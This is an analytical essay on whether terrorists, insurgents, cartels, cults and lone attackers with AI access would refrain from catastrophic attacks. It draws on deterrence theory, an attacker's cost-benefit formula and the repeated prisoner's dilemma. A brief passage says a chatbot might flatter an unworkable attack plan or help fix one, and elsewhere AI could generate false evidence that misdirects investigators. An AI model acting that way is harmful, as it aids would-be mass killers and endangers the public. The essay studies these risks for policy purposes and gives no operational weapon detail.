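# Deterrence and the prisoner's dilemma: would non-state actors refrain from AI-enabled catastrophic attacks?

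## The question and the terms it uses

Deterrence means discouraging people from doing harm by convincing them that they would suffer for it or that it would be unlikely to work. Strategists developed the theory in the 1950s and 1960s with governments in mind, above all those with nuclear weapons. More recently, some people have applied the same reasoning to terrorists, cults, criminals and lone attackers who gain access to capable AI. They argue that such attackers might soon be able to kill on a scale that once took a state, but would mostly hold back because a catastrophe would ruin them too. They sometimes draw on the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both end up worse off if both betray than if both cooperate.

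Whether "non-state actors" would refrain is several questions, and the answers may differ. Suppose an AI system could help either of two users start an epidemic. One is an insurgent group that governs and taxes a province and wants the national government to recognise its rule. The other is a man acting alone who expects to die in his attack. The insurgents have obvious reasons to refrain, since an epidemic would kill the people who pay their taxes, and an army that now tolerates them would attack. Neither reason applies to the man. If he refrains, it is for some other reason, perhaps because he has no wish to kill strangers, lacks the patience for months of laboratory work, or thinks it wrong.

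### Non-state actors, catastrophic attacks and uplift

A non-state actor is a group or person acting without a government's authority. Kyle Chan's *AI risks from non-state actors*, an essay for a dialogue between American and Chinese security specialists, includes individuals, terrorist networks, criminal organisations and other malicious groups. The distinction is less clear when governments arm and train proxies. This matters for deterrence because a retaliating government can hold a sponsor responsible, but a cult or a person acting alone usually has no sponsor.

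A catastrophic attack is one that aims to kill thousands of people or more, or to do damage on that scale, even if it fails. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, are near the bottom of this range, and nearly all other terrorism falls below it.

Organisations use the word "uplift" in different ways, several of which are compared in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026). RAND, an American research organisation, applies it to any gain in human performance that comes from access to AI. The British government's AI institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic concentrates on weapons but does not define a method, while OpenAI seldom uses the term and then means the change from one version of a model to another. The relevant measure for an attacker's choices is the extra ability AI gives a person beyond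 other tools, such as web search. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes a trial that measured something close to this. Novices with access to several leading AI models performed biosecurity knowledge tasks about four times more accurately than novices with ordinary internet search, though doing well on such tasks is still some way short of being able to carry out an attack.

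### Five types of actor

AI companies mostly describe attackers by what they can do. Zhang reviewed the published safety policies of twelve developers and found labels such as "low and moderate skill actors", which were usually undefined. Magic, which builds coding models, was unusually specific and described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and a million dollars' worth of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker. Zhang's own scheme is more exact. Its six attributes, which include technical sophistication and time horizon, all concern capacity. They help a company design a test, but they don't cover whether the person would want to attack or what might deter them.

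In *Deterring Terrorism* (2006), the political scientists Trager and Zagorcheva classified groups by how much they value their political goals over things like life, liberty and property, and by whether a state could accommodate some of those goals. Judging whether actors would show restraint requires a similar classification, based on what they want and what they stand to lose. Two kinds of goal matter most here. An actor with a coercive goal uses violence to win concessions, support or money from an audience that must survive to give them. An actor with a mass-casualty goal wants the deaths themselves, whatever anyone concedes afterwards.

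| Type | Usual goal | What it stands to lose | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political group with a constituency | Coercive: concessions, recognition | Recruits, money and sympathy from the people it claims to represent | Irish Republican Army |
| Territorial insurgents | Coercive: control of land, autonomy | Territory, revenue, a civilian population, known bases | Moro Islamic Liberation Front, in the southern Philippines |
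| Profit-seeking criminals | Coercive: money | Income, freedom, the market they live off | Mexican drug cartels |
| Apocalyptic or mass-casualty group | Mass-casualty | Possibly the organisation itself, if its members value it | Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995 |
| Lone attacker | Either, and often unclear | Life and liberty, if the attacker still values them | Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber" |

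Real groups can fit more than one of these rows. Some cartels control territory, and a political group can contain a faction that wants deaths. Groups with coercive goals can also be very violent. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) reports that cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022. Groups like these may have good reason to avoid a catastrophe and still use any new technology they can get to kill on a smaller scale.

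Members of a group also differ in what they want and how strongly they want it. Trager and Zagorcheva point out that a large attack needs leaders, financiers, supporters and people to handle supplies, as well as the people who carry it out, and that financiers are sometimes less fanatical than the rest. A government may therefore be able to deter the financiers even if it cannot deter the attackers. This option mostly disappears against a lone attacker, and AI could make that problem more common if it lets one person do work that used to need a network.

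### How deterrence works

Trager and Zagorcheva define deterrence as a threat or action that increases an adversary's expected losses from some behaviour, combined with an offer, often unspoken, of something better if the adversary refrains. Defense Priorities (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise includes an implicit assurance that an adversary who holds back will not suffer for it. If an army means to destroy a group of insurgents whatever they do, threatening to destroy them for starting an epidemic gives them no reason to refrain. Deterrence therefore requires at least one outcome that both sides prefer to all-out harm, and no such outcome exists when their preferences are exactly opposed.

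A threat also has to be credible, meaning the adversary must believe that the other side has the capability and the will to carry it out. Will depends partly on incentives, so adversaries may not believe a government's threat to retaliate if retaliating would leave the government worse off than doing nothing. The promise must be credible too, and strengthening one can weaken the other. In Trager and Zagorcheva's Cold War example, extra nuclear weapons make a threat of retaliation stronger, but they may also convince the other side that an attack is coming whatever it does.

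The usual division of deterrence into punishment and denial comes from the political scientist Glenn Snyder's *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). Deterrence by punishment threatens something the attacker values, such as an insurgent group's headquarters, to raise the attacker's estimate of what an attack would lose them. Deterrence by denial makes success look unlikely or small, to lower the attacker's estimate of the chance of gaining anything. Stockpiled vaccines can deter in this way if the attacker knows about them and expects them to work. A settled policy of never making concessions to terrorists is also deterrence by denial, at least against groups that want concessions.

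Punishment requires more of the deterrer than denial does. The deterrer must be able to threaten something the attacker values more than the expected gain from attacking. Punishment also usually requires attribution, which means working out who carried out an attack well enough to act on it. Denial doesn't require knowing who or where the attacker is, so it may be the only one of the two that can have any effect on an anonymous attacker who expects to die.

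Deterrence is easily confused with compellence, defence and persuasion. Deterrence is a threat to act if the adversary does something. Compellence, a term from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a threat to act unless the adversary does something, such as hand over hostages. Defence reduces the damage when deterrence fails, so a secret stock of vaccine can protect a population without deterring an attack. Persuasion tries to change what people want without imposing a penalty. Later writers have stretched the concept of deterrence towards persuasion. For example, NSI (2024), a research company, lists "deterrence by delegitimization" among its models of deterring terrorists. This means attacking the religious or moral case for violence in the hope that fewer people will take part or approve.

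The claim that attackers would bring ruin on themselves combines two different fears. One is fear of retaliation, which is deterrence by punishment. The other is fear of the weapon itself, as when a contagious disease spreads back to the group that released it. The second fear doesn't depend on anyone making a threat, and Trager and Zagorcheva's definition of deterrence would exclude it because they require the deterring side to impose the costs in at least some circumstances. The distinction matters because a government can strengthen a threat of retaliation and an attacker can hope to evade it by staying hidden, but anonymity gives no protection against an epidemic.

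### What "rational" means

In this literature, a rational actor is one who chooses means that fit their ends. A rational actor need not have decent ends or be clinically sane. Someone who wants as many deaths as possible, and who carefully compares methods to find the deadliest, is behaving rationally. So the common reply that terrorists are rational and will therefore hold back needs a further claim about what they want.

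People who seem fanatical may still be deterrable. Trager and Zagorcheva cite research showing that terrorist groups usually rank their goals and choose strategies to suit them, and they quote the political scientist Robert Jervis's remark that deterrence theory needs "much less than full rationality". An attacker only has to care enough about gains and losses for a change in them to affect the decision. This evidence is mostly about organisations, however, and they acknowledge that it may not hold for every individual. It applies poorly to lone attackers, who have no colleagues to argue with and no organisation to preserve.

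Morgan (2011), in *Non-State Actors, Nuclear Next Use, and Deterrence*, is much more pessimistic about deterring terrorists, because many have no fear of death, own no accumulated assets that a state could threaten, and expect retaliation to spread hatred of their enemy. He also says that much of their behaviour is widely considered irrational, but a person with those aims and circumstances could reason perfectly well and still be very hard to deter. The result of an attacker's calculation depends on what the attacker puts into it, and the calculation can be written down precisely enough to see which quantities matter.

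### Why AI raises the question

Catastrophic attacks by non-state actors have been rare, but much of that record may reflect inability rather than restraint. Kempkey and colleagues judge that the main barriers have historically been practical, since groups needed materials, organisation and a way to get from a plan to an attack. If a group could never have built a catastrophic weapon, the fact that it didn't use one is little evidence of what it would do if it had one.

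Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that AI changes this. He starts from the premise that mass killing requires both motive and ability, and suggests that the two have tended not to occur in the same person. Someone able to release a plague probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined temperament, and so has a lot to lose. The "disturbed loner" who wants to kill many people usually lacks the skill and the discipline. If AI can supply the skill, by walking an ordinary person through each step and fixing mistakes, the loner gains the ability without the expert's reasons to hold back.

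In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) separates the number of people capable of an attack from the intent rate, the share of them who try in a given year. If AI made ten times as many people capable and the intent rate stayed the same, attempts would rise tenfold. If Amodei is right about who would become capable through AI, the intent rate would rise as well, and the danger would be greater than past experience with trained scientists suggests.

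Amodei also gives what he considers the best objection, that being able to carry out an attack doesn't make someone want to. Biological attacks may not appeal to violent people, because the attacker could easily catch the disease, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it does not fit the military fantasies that many attackers have. Months of careful work may also be more than most disturbed individuals can manage, even with an AI to guide them. He accepts that this may offer some protection but calls it "very flimsy", because motives change and a single exception could kill millions. His argument is about how much risk to tolerate and leaves open how common the exceptions are.

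It is also uncertain how much AI has changed attackers' abilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI systems match or exceed experts on many tests of knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and that they can lower the expertise an attacker needs. It also finds substantial uncertainty about the effect on overall risk, partly because an attacker still has to obtain materials and produce the weapon.

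### Four explanations for an attack that does not happen

When a group or person with access to capable AI does not attempt a catastrophic attack, there are at least four possible explanations. More than one can be true of the same actor.

An actor with *no wish* to attack has no use for mass death. This probably describes nearly everyone, including most criminals, whose business depends on living customers and victims. Neither greater ability nor a weaker threat of punishment would lead these actors to attack.

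*No ability* means that the actor would attack but cannot, or believes that an attack would fail. AI bears most directly on this explanation. A chatbot could prompt an attempt by convincing a novice that a hopeless plan will work. Deterrence by denial has the opposite effect, because it persuades actors that an attack would fail.

An actor restrained by *fear of consequences* could attack and sees something to gain, but expects to lose more. The feared consequences include retaliation, prison, infection by one's own weapon, and the loss of supporters. Kempkey and colleagues note that groups with close ties to a local population risk alienating the people who supply their recruits, resources and legitimacy. This restraint should weaken when attackers think they can stay anonymous, unless they fear a consequence that anonymity does not remove.

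*Moral or group norms* restrain an actor who could attack, might gain from it and might escape punishment, but regards the act as forbidden. Morgan takes up the strategist Lawrence Freedman's hope that deterrence can eventually teach actors to accept limits and restrain themselves. Freedman was thinking of the international system, though, and a cult that has isolated itself may learn different rules.

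A year without an attack fits all four explanations equally well. To distinguish them, researchers need cases where one condition changes and the others stay roughly the same, such as when a group gains a new capability or a person gets the chance to do harm unobserved. Fear and norms are the hardest pair to distinguish. For example, an insurgent commander who forbids poisoning a city's water may think it wrong, and may also know that his own villages would turn on him if he allowed it.

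## When refraining is the attacker's better choice

An attacker who holds back out of fear has compared two futures, one with the attack and one without it. A simple version of that comparison fits on one line. The actor attacks only if

pB − qL − c > V

In this formula, p is the chance that the attack succeeds and B is how much success is worth to the attacker. The chance that someone identifies and punishes the attacker is q, and L is what the attacker would then lose. Preparation takes c in money, time and effort, whether or not the attack works. V is the value of what the actor keeps by refraining, such as peace talks, a quiet life or a clear conscience. To avoid double counting, V includes only what the actor would lose by attacking even if nobody ever punished them, with losses that come only from punishment counted in L.

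All six quantities are the attacker's own estimates, so B can be high even when the attacker's aims horrify everyone else. Trager and Zagorcheva give a shorter rule: an attacker or helper holds back when the risks of detection and punishment outweigh the benefits of a successful attack multiplied by the chance of success. The formula adds c because AI may make preparation much cheaper, and V because people differ widely in what they would give up.

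Deterrence by punishment raises q or L, while deterrence by denial lowers p or raises c. Fear of the weapon itself lowers B, because the harm comes when the attack succeeds. If an insurgent group values the damage an epidemic would do to its enemy at 100 but counts the deaths in its own villages as a loss of 300, B is −200. Anything that makes the attack more likely to succeed, including AI, then makes it less attractive to the group.

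*Deterrence and Influence in Counterterrorism* (Davis and Jenkins, 2002), a RAND study for the American defence research agency DARPA, proposed making more use of attackers' fear of harming their own people. It suggested that the United States encourage opinion-formers in the Middle East to discuss how an epidemic released in America would reach their own region, where medical care was poorer. Davis and Jenkins also thought it would be "folly" to rely entirely on attackers deterring themselves. They saw no sign that terrorists of the time feared even mass-casualty retaliation. A warning about disease also only restrains people who believe it and care about those who would die.

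### Two attackers with the same record

Suppose that a political group and a lone attacker both value a successful catastrophic attack at 100. The numbers here are invented, and only their relative sizes matter. The group thinks there is a 60% chance that a government would identify and punish it, at a loss of 200, and it values refraining at 10. The lone attacker expects to die in the attack, and so to lose nothing from punishment, and values the life given up at only 1. Each starts with a 5% chance of success and loses 5 in preparing the attack. AI then raises the chance of success to 50% and cuts the preparation loss to 1.

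| | Political group | Lone attacker who expects to die |
|---|---|---|
| Value of refraining (V) | 10 | 1 |
| Value of attacking before AI | 5 − 120 − 5 = −120 | 5 − 0 − 5 = 0 |
| Choice before AI | Refrain | Refrain |
| Value of attacking with AI | 50 − 120 − 1 = −71 | 50 − 0 − 1 = 49 |
| Choice with AI | Refrain | Attack |

Before AI, only poor odds and the trouble of preparing held the lone attacker back, but an observer who saw that neither actor had ever attempted a catastrophic attack might conclude that both feared the consequences. Rearranging the formula shows that an attack is worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeds (V + qL + c) / B. For the lone attacker this threshold was 6% before AI, so a slight improvement on the existing 5% chance would have been enough. For the group it was 135%, so no chance of success could have made the attack worthwhile.

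The group's past restraint is also no evidence that the government's threat works. Before AI, the group would have refrained even if it had been certain of escaping punishment, because an attack would have been worth 5 − 5 = 0, which is less than 10. Once AI has improved its odds, only that threat restrains it, and it would attack if it believed its chance of being punished had fallen below about 20%. Either actor's past restraint is weak evidence of what it would do with better tools.

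A group may also refrain from small attacks while it builds the capability for a larger one, which Trager and Zagorcheva call "temporary deterrence". They expect such groups not to wait long, since the authorities may discover them. But if AI systems improve every year, an attacker has an additional reason to wait, because next year's attempt would be more likely to succeed. The value of that later attempt counts towards V today, so the formula can favor refraining even for someone who fully intends to attack.

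### The case against deterring terrorists

After September 11, many American officials and scholars doubted that a calculation like this could restrain terrorists. The Bush administration wrote in its 2002 National Security Strategy that "traditional concepts of deterrence will not work against a terrorist enemy". The political scientist Richard Betts saw only "limited efficacy" in deterrence for modern counterterrorism. Robert Pape, who studies suicide attacks, argued that many terrorists are willing to die and so do not fear punishment.

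Davis and Jenkins called the concept of deterrence "both too limiting and too naive" for the war on terrorism. One reason was that deterrence normally involves a trade, but the United States was trying to eradicate al-Qaida, and al-Qaida knew it. They also wrote that terrorism was a way of life for many terrorists and brought them status and power, and that followers who felt betrayed might kill a leader who advised restraint. In the formula, refraining would then have little or even negative value for such people.

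However, Davis and Jenkins didn't think threats were useless. They found that even hardened terrorists dislike operational risk, and that leaders worry about appearing to lose. A foot soldier may accept certain death and still care a great deal about whether the mission succeeds, since dying in a failed attack is much less appealing. Davis and Jenkins preferred the term "influence", which covers everything from winning people over to crushing one group as a warning to the next. Their disagreement with Trager and Zagorcheva is therefore partly about what should count as deterrence.

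Trager and Zagorcheva group the sceptics' arguments into three objections. Terrorists may be irrational, in which case they don't make the calculation. They may be so highly motivated that no available punishment could outweigh the gain. Or they may lack what Betts calls a "return address", which makes it hard to find anyone to retaliate against, so q is close to zero.

Evidence that terrorist groups rank their goals counts against the claim that they are irrational. Groups also often put interest ahead of ideology, as when al-Qaida cooperated with Iraq's secular Baathists against the United States.

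On the return address, they argue that states with enough resources devoted to the search can find members of terrorist groups, particularly when a group has a known base. A state can also set back a group's cause without finding its members, by aiding the government the group is fighting, supporting the group's rivals, or restricting its fundraising and travel. Less motivated people may hold back even when the chance of capture is modest, as ordinary criminals do although the police cannot catch all of them.

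These replies mostly assume that the state knows which group was responsible but has trouble locating its members. That is often reasonable for a bombing campaign, because the group wants people to know its demands. The assumption is much weaker for an epidemic that nobody claims, and a government can't arm the rivals of a group it hasn't identified.

Another limit is that a government able to punish one group may lack the resources to punish several at once. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest threatening to concentrate on whichever group proves most dangerous. Each group then has a reason to be a little less violent than the others, and no reason to trust them if they propose to coordinate. This could work on organisations that expect to still exist after an attack, but a lone attacker planning a single attack has no need to look less dangerous than anyone else.

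### Threatening the cause

Trager and Zagorcheva regard motivation as the most serious of the three objections. Their answer depends on classifying groups by how strongly they are motivated and by whether the state could tolerate some of their aims.

| | Some aims the state could accommodate | Aims exactly opposed to the state's |
|---|---|---|
| Less motivated | Threaten life, liberty or property, especially early in a plot | The same threats |
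| Highly motivated | Threaten the political aims themselves | No lasting deterrence by punishment, at most a delay |

They think denial can help against all four kinds of actor. For punishment to deter, the attacker must both understand and believe the threat. Retaliation that hurts the state in the short run may still be worthwhile if it makes the state's next threat more believable.

Inaction can have the opposite effect. The United States responded with military force to only three of roughly 2,400 anti-American terrorist incidents between 1983 and 1998. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Osama bin Laden may have taken American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia as evidence that the country was unwilling to accept the losses that come with fighting.

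It may seem odd that a threat could restrain people who are ready to die. But someone who would die for a cause usually cares a great deal about whether it succeeds. Suppose that a group values its cause at G, that a successful attack would raise the cause's chance of success by a, and that punishment would lower that chance by d. Then B = aG and L = dG. Dividing the whole formula by G gives:

pa − qd > (c + V) / G

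If G is extremely large, the right-hand side is close to zero, and the decision depends almost entirely on whether pa is greater than qd, not on how devoted the group is. For example, suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success and would then improve the prospects of autonomy by 10 percentage points, while there is a 60% chance of a punishment that would set those prospects back by 20 points. The expected gain is 5 points and the expected loss is 12, so even a fanatical member should refrain. But if the attack would help the cause on balance, threats of prison or death will hardly matter.

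To use this kind of threat, a state needs some influence over something the group wants. Trager and Zagorcheva argue that this is common, because the vast majority of the 42 foreign terrorist organisations then on the American list were mainly concerned with local conflicts. The United States could offer to stay out of such a conflict and threaten to intervene if the group helped al-Qaida, which is roughly how they interpret American policy towards the Moro Islamic Liberation Front. A state can also tolerate a lower level of violence while threatening a severe response to anything worse, as they believe Israel and Hezbollah came to do after 1996. This may be the most realistic way to deter catastrophic attacks by insurgents, but it leaves them free to continue ordinary ones.

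The state must be able to withdraw the concession. Releasing prisoners, for example, gives a state little further influence over a group whose members don't fear capture. A state that destroys a group's hope of achieving its local goals can also lose the ability to threaten those goals. Trager and Zagorcheva suggest that Egypt's success against Islamic Jihad may have been one reason its founder, Ayman al-Zawahiri, turned to new targets and joined forces with bin Laden.

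Trager and Zagorcheva acknowledge that none of this works on a highly motivated attacker whose aims are exactly opposed to the state's. They believe that few groups fit this description, and that for the United States only parts of al-Qaida did. The proportion of groups that a state can deter is a reasonable basis for setting priorities when a large attack requires a large organisation. It is much less informative if one person can cause a catastrophe, because lone attackers don't appear on any list of organisations and a very small number of exceptions could do enormous damage.

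### Early stages and less committed helpers

A large attack takes a long time to prepare. Trager and Zagorcheva trace the September 11 plot back to 1996, when Mohamed Atta began planning and recruiting in Hamburg. Over the next five years, the plotters arranged money, visas, accommodation and flight lessons. They could have been discovered at any stage, or could have decided that the plan was no longer worth pursuing.

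Threats are more effective at the start of a plot because success is still unlikely. If someone values success at 100 and gives a new plot a 5% chance, the prospect is worth 5 to them, and an expected punishment of 6 is enough to deter them. On the day of the attack the chance might be 90%, and the expected punishment would have to exceed 90. By then the plotters have also spent the money and effort that preparation requires, so these no longer discourage them. The first stages of a plot are often the hardest to detect, which weakens early threats, but a lower chance of detection can still be enough to deter.

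Governments can also threaten the less committed people who help with an attack. Financiers have property that a government can seize, and a major attack gives investigators a reason to trace the money. Morgan, who is otherwise pessimistic about deterring terrorists, thinks threats against those who provide materials, money or transport are potentially more effective. Researchers used to treat terrorism as a single act. They now examine recruitment, financing, training, weapons acquisition, planning and execution separately, and ask whom a government might influence at each stage. Sin (2024), in *Conceptualizing Deterrence of Terrorism in the Era of Strategic Competition*, considers this change one of the main advances of the past twenty years.

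States are the most important helpers in the nuclear case. Litwak (2016, *Deterring Nuclear Terrorism*) accepts that al-Qaida and the Islamic State (ISIS) are beyond deterrence. But a terrorist group that wanted a nuclear weapon would need one of the nine nuclear-armed states, or one of the 26 that then held weapons-grade material in civilian stocks, to sell it a weapon or material or fail to secure them, and those governments have a great deal to lose. Trager and Zagorcheva add that retaliation is likely to be in proportion to the attack, so a state that goes unpunished for sponsoring minor terrorism has good reason to keep the attacks it sponsors well below catastrophic scale.

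Analysts disagree about how far to take such threats. Davis and Jenkins recommended that the United States threaten any state or organisation that even tolerated terrorists' efforts to get weapons of mass destruction, and that it accept a lower standard of evidence when assigning guilt. Litwak is more cautious, because too much emphasis on punishment can make a government less willing to cooperate in securing its weapons and materials. For example, a state that has lost track of some nuclear material might keep quiet about it.

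AI may weaken this approach, since an attacker who gets technical advice from software needs fewer helpers. The police can frighten a human accomplice or persuade one to inform on the others, but software has no life, liberty or property to threaten. The company that runs the software can still refuse requests and report suspicious ones, and authorities can still pressure sellers of physical materials. Threats against state sponsors will matter less for any attack that doesn't need a state's weapons, territory or money.

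### Misjudged odds

An attacker can reason well and still make a bad decision, because the quantities in the formula are estimates. Suppose the lone attacker's real chance of success before AI is 1%, but he believes it is 10%. He expects the attack to be worth 10 − 5 = 5, more than the value of 1 he places on refraining, so he attacks. Errors like this change how many attacks are attempted but not how likely each one is to succeed.

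There is some evidence that terrorist leaders are too optimistic about what their attacks will achieve. In Forest's *Special Double Issue on Terrorist Decision-Making* (2012), the political scientists Max Abrahms and Karolina Lula ask why groups whose leaders seem rational continue to attack civilians when such attacks rarely achieve their political aims. They cite a study of 648 terrorist groups active between 1968 and 2006, only 4% of which obtained their strategic demands. They propose that leaders draw false lessons from guerrilla campaigns, which mainly attack soldiers and achieve their aims much more often.

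To test this, Abrahms and Lula analysed 98 of bin Laden's interviews, letters and religious rulings from 1994 to 2004, looking for the past campaigns he used to predict victory over the United States. He mentioned non-state campaigns 65 times, and every one was a guerrilla campaign against troops. He most often cited those that preceded the Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan and the American withdrawals from Lebanon and Somalia. Instead of retreating after the September 11 attacks, the United States increased its troop presence in the Persian Gulf fifteenfold, according to Abrahms and Lula.

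This is suggestive, but it concerns only one leader, and a victory he liked to mention may not have been the reason for his decision. Abrahms and Lula included private statements to reduce the risk that they were measuring only propaganda. Their finding is also mainly about B, because bin Laden's organisation was capable of carrying out the attack, but he was wrong about what its success would achieve politically.

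Mistakes about p are more relevant to what a chatbot might do. If a chatbot praises an unworkable plan, it could lead to more attempts but few more successes. Explaining why the plan would fail might discourage the attacker, or might help him fix it.

### Leaders, members and promises

The formula treats a group as one person, but leaders and members can have quite different incentives. A leader may enjoy power and want the organisation to survive, while a recruit who has volunteered for a suicide attack has little to lose. In Forest's collection, the political scientist Jacob Shapiro reviews research on how leaders struggle to control their operatives, and cites al-Qaida in Iraq's excessive violence against other Sunni organisations as an example. Some research also suggests that well-funded groups attract opportunists, who are harder to discipline.

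A threat that restrains the leaders may therefore fail to restrain the group. This has mattered less for catastrophic attacks when a breakaway member would have needed the leaders' money, experts and equipment. If AI makes those less necessary, the threat has to restrain each member separately. If 100 members could each act alone, and each had an independent 99% chance of refraining, the chance that all of them would refrain would be about 37%.

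The calculation also changes if the state's promise of restraint isn't believable. Suppose the political group in the example learns that the army intends to destroy it whatever the group does. Refraining is now worth −200. With AI, attacking is worth 50 − 200 − 1 = −151, which is a smaller loss.

This is why Davis and Jenkins thought eradication and deterrence were so hard to combine. Sin describes a possible way round the problem called intrawar deterrence, in which a government fights a group by conventional means while separately deterring it from seeking chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This works only if the group still has something to lose, such as territory, the safety of its families or the hope of a settlement, and a group facing certain destruction may have none of these.

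### How AI could change each term

AI most clearly affects p and c. An AI system that supplies missing expertise raises the chance of success and saves the attacker time and money. Shapiro reviews research that includes a model in which groups with little capital start with small attacks and risk large ones as their resources grow. If AI makes ambitious attacks cheaper, groups might attempt them sooner. AI can also lower p by helping defenders detect an outbreak, develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software, and the net effect may differ by weapon.

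AI could raise or lower q. An attacker with fewer accomplices has fewer people who might talk, and AI can generate false evidence that points investigators towards someone else. *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* (Paxton, 2024) is a collection of essays mainly about governments. In separate essays, Gregory Lewis notes that one attraction of biological weapons is the prospect of using them covertly and escaping responsibility, and Clarisse Bertherat and colleagues warn that AI-generated disinformation is making it easier to misrepresent evidence about weapons programmes. But a person who asks a company's chatbot for help leaves a record, unlike someone who runs a model on their own computer. AI may also help investigators search large amounts of evidence.

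For the political group in the example, q is the term that matters most. A government could make up for a lower chance of punishment by making the punishment harsher, but only up to a limit. If q fell from 0.6 to 0.15, L would have to rise from 200 to 800 to keep the expected loss at 120. Sin also cites work on terrorism by Michael Wolfowicz and colleagues, which found, according to its title, that more arrests and convictions deter but longer sentences do not.

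The lone attacker is indifferent to q after the attack, because L is zero. But being identified beforehand does matter, since an arrest would stop the attack. Early detection lowers p in the formula, so it can discourage even someone who expects to die.

Some attackers would welcome retaliation because they expect it to spread hatred of their enemy, and Trager and Zagorcheva accept that provoking it is sometimes the purpose of an attack. L is then negative. If a group values retaliation at 50, a 60% chance of it adds 30 to the value of attacking. Better identification of attackers would then make the attack more attractive by making retaliation more likely.

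AI could also affect B and V, though less directly. If it makes much deadlier attacks possible, B rises for someone who wants deaths, but may fall for a group that needs living people to grant it concessions. V depends on what people would be giving up. Shapiro cites evidence from the Israeli-Palestinian conflict that the supply of skilled operatives varies with economic conditions, which is consistent with people being less willing to take part when they have better alternatives. V could fall for some people if AI causes widespread job loss, and rise if AI improves their lives. It is hard to say how much this would matter for the few people who would consider mass murder.

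A government can most readily change the terms p and c for an attacker like the one in the example, who fears no punishment and has little to go back to. In Paxton's collection, Jaime Yassif, Shayna Korol and Angela Kane similarly argue that the most effective strategy against non-state actors seeking biological weapons is to limit their capabilities. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, another contributor, warns about relying on deterrence by denial. She considers defences against biological weapons generally weak, and thinks that pointing to these defences as a deterrent could encourage states and terrorist groups to seek the weapons.

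## What the prisoner's dilemma does and does not explain

An attacker who follows the deterrence formula treats the chance of punishment as fixed, but governments and rival groups also make choices, based partly on what they expect the attacker to do. Game theory is the mathematical study of such decisions, in which each player's best choice may depend on what the others choose. Its best-known example is the prisoner's dilemma. In the game's basic form, the predicted outcome is that both players attack, although people sometimes cite it as a reason to expect restraint.

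### A single round

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who worked at RAND, devised the game in 1950 and persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied its story, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives a version. A prosecutor holds two suspects in separate cells and offers each a deal for confessing. Each suspect does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

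In a security version of the game, refraining replaces staying silent and attacking replaces confessing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B refrains | B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A attacks | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each payoff has a conventional letter. T = 5 is the temptation payoff for attacking an opponent who refrains, R = 3 is the reward for mutual restraint, P = 1 is the punishment when both attack, and S = 0 is the "sucker's" payoff for refraining while the other attacks. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever T > R > P > S.

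If B refrains, A gets 5 by attacking and 3 by refraining. If B attacks, A gets 1 by attacking and 0 by refraining. Attacking is better in both cases, so game theorists say that it dominates refraining. The same is true for B. Both therefore attack and get 1 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had refrained. A promise to refrain doesn't help, because each player would gain by breaking it.

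So the fact that mutual attack is bad for both players gives neither a reason to hold back. Restraint is rational only if the players expect to meet again or value the outcomes differently.

### Repeated rounds

When the same two players expect to meet again, each can punish an attack in later rounds. The simplest such strategy, called "grim", is to refrain until the other player attacks and then attack forever. John Nash described it in his comments on a draft of Flood and Dresher's work.

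Whether the threat works depends on the discount factor, δ, a number from 0 to 1 for how much a player values the next round against this one. If δ is 0.9, a point in the next round is worth 0.9 points now, and a point in the round after that is worth 0.81. Against an opponent who plays grim, the two options are worth:

Refrain forever: R + δR + δ²R + … = R / (1 − δ)

Attack now: T + δP + δ²P + … = T + δP / (1 − δ)

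Refraining is at least as good as attacking when

δ ≥ (T − R) / (T − P) = (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5

A player who values the next round at least half as much as this one can therefore rationally refrain.

The discount factor can also represent the chance that there will be a next round. Suppose an insurgent group is perfectly patient but expects a 60% chance each year that the army will destroy it. Its discount factor is then at most 0.4, which is too low for the threat of punishment to restrain it. This is another reason eradication and deterrence are hard to combine.

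Reaching the threshold only makes restraint possible. If each player expects the other to attack in every round, attacking is still the best reply. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) therefore also considers whether a player would still refrain if the other were equally likely to play grim or to always attack. With the payoffs above, this stricter test raises the threshold from 0.5 to 0.6. At a discount factor of 0.55, which passes only the first test, a player would need to be at least 69% sure that the other will play grim in order to refrain. At 0.9, 6% is enough. People in laboratory games often fail to cooperate even when the payoffs and discount factor pass both tests.

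### Adding attribution

The calculation so far assumes that the victim always knows who attacked. Suppose instead that the victim identifies the attacker with probability a. An attack brings an immediate gain of T − R. With probability a, it also leads to a loss of R − P in every later round. Refraining is at least as good when

a · δ/(1 − δ) · (R − P) ≥ T − R

If a = 1, this gives the same threshold as before, 0.5. If a = 0.25, then δ/(1 − δ) must be at least 4, and the threshold rises to 0.8. With these payoffs, the threshold is always 1/(1 + a).

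| Chance of attribution (a) | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.25 | 0.8 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 |
| 0 | No value below 1 is enough |

The formula compares refraining forever with attacking once and then, if not identified, going back to refraining. The threshold is the same for a player who plans to attack in every round until caught, because that player faces the same choice after each untraced attack.

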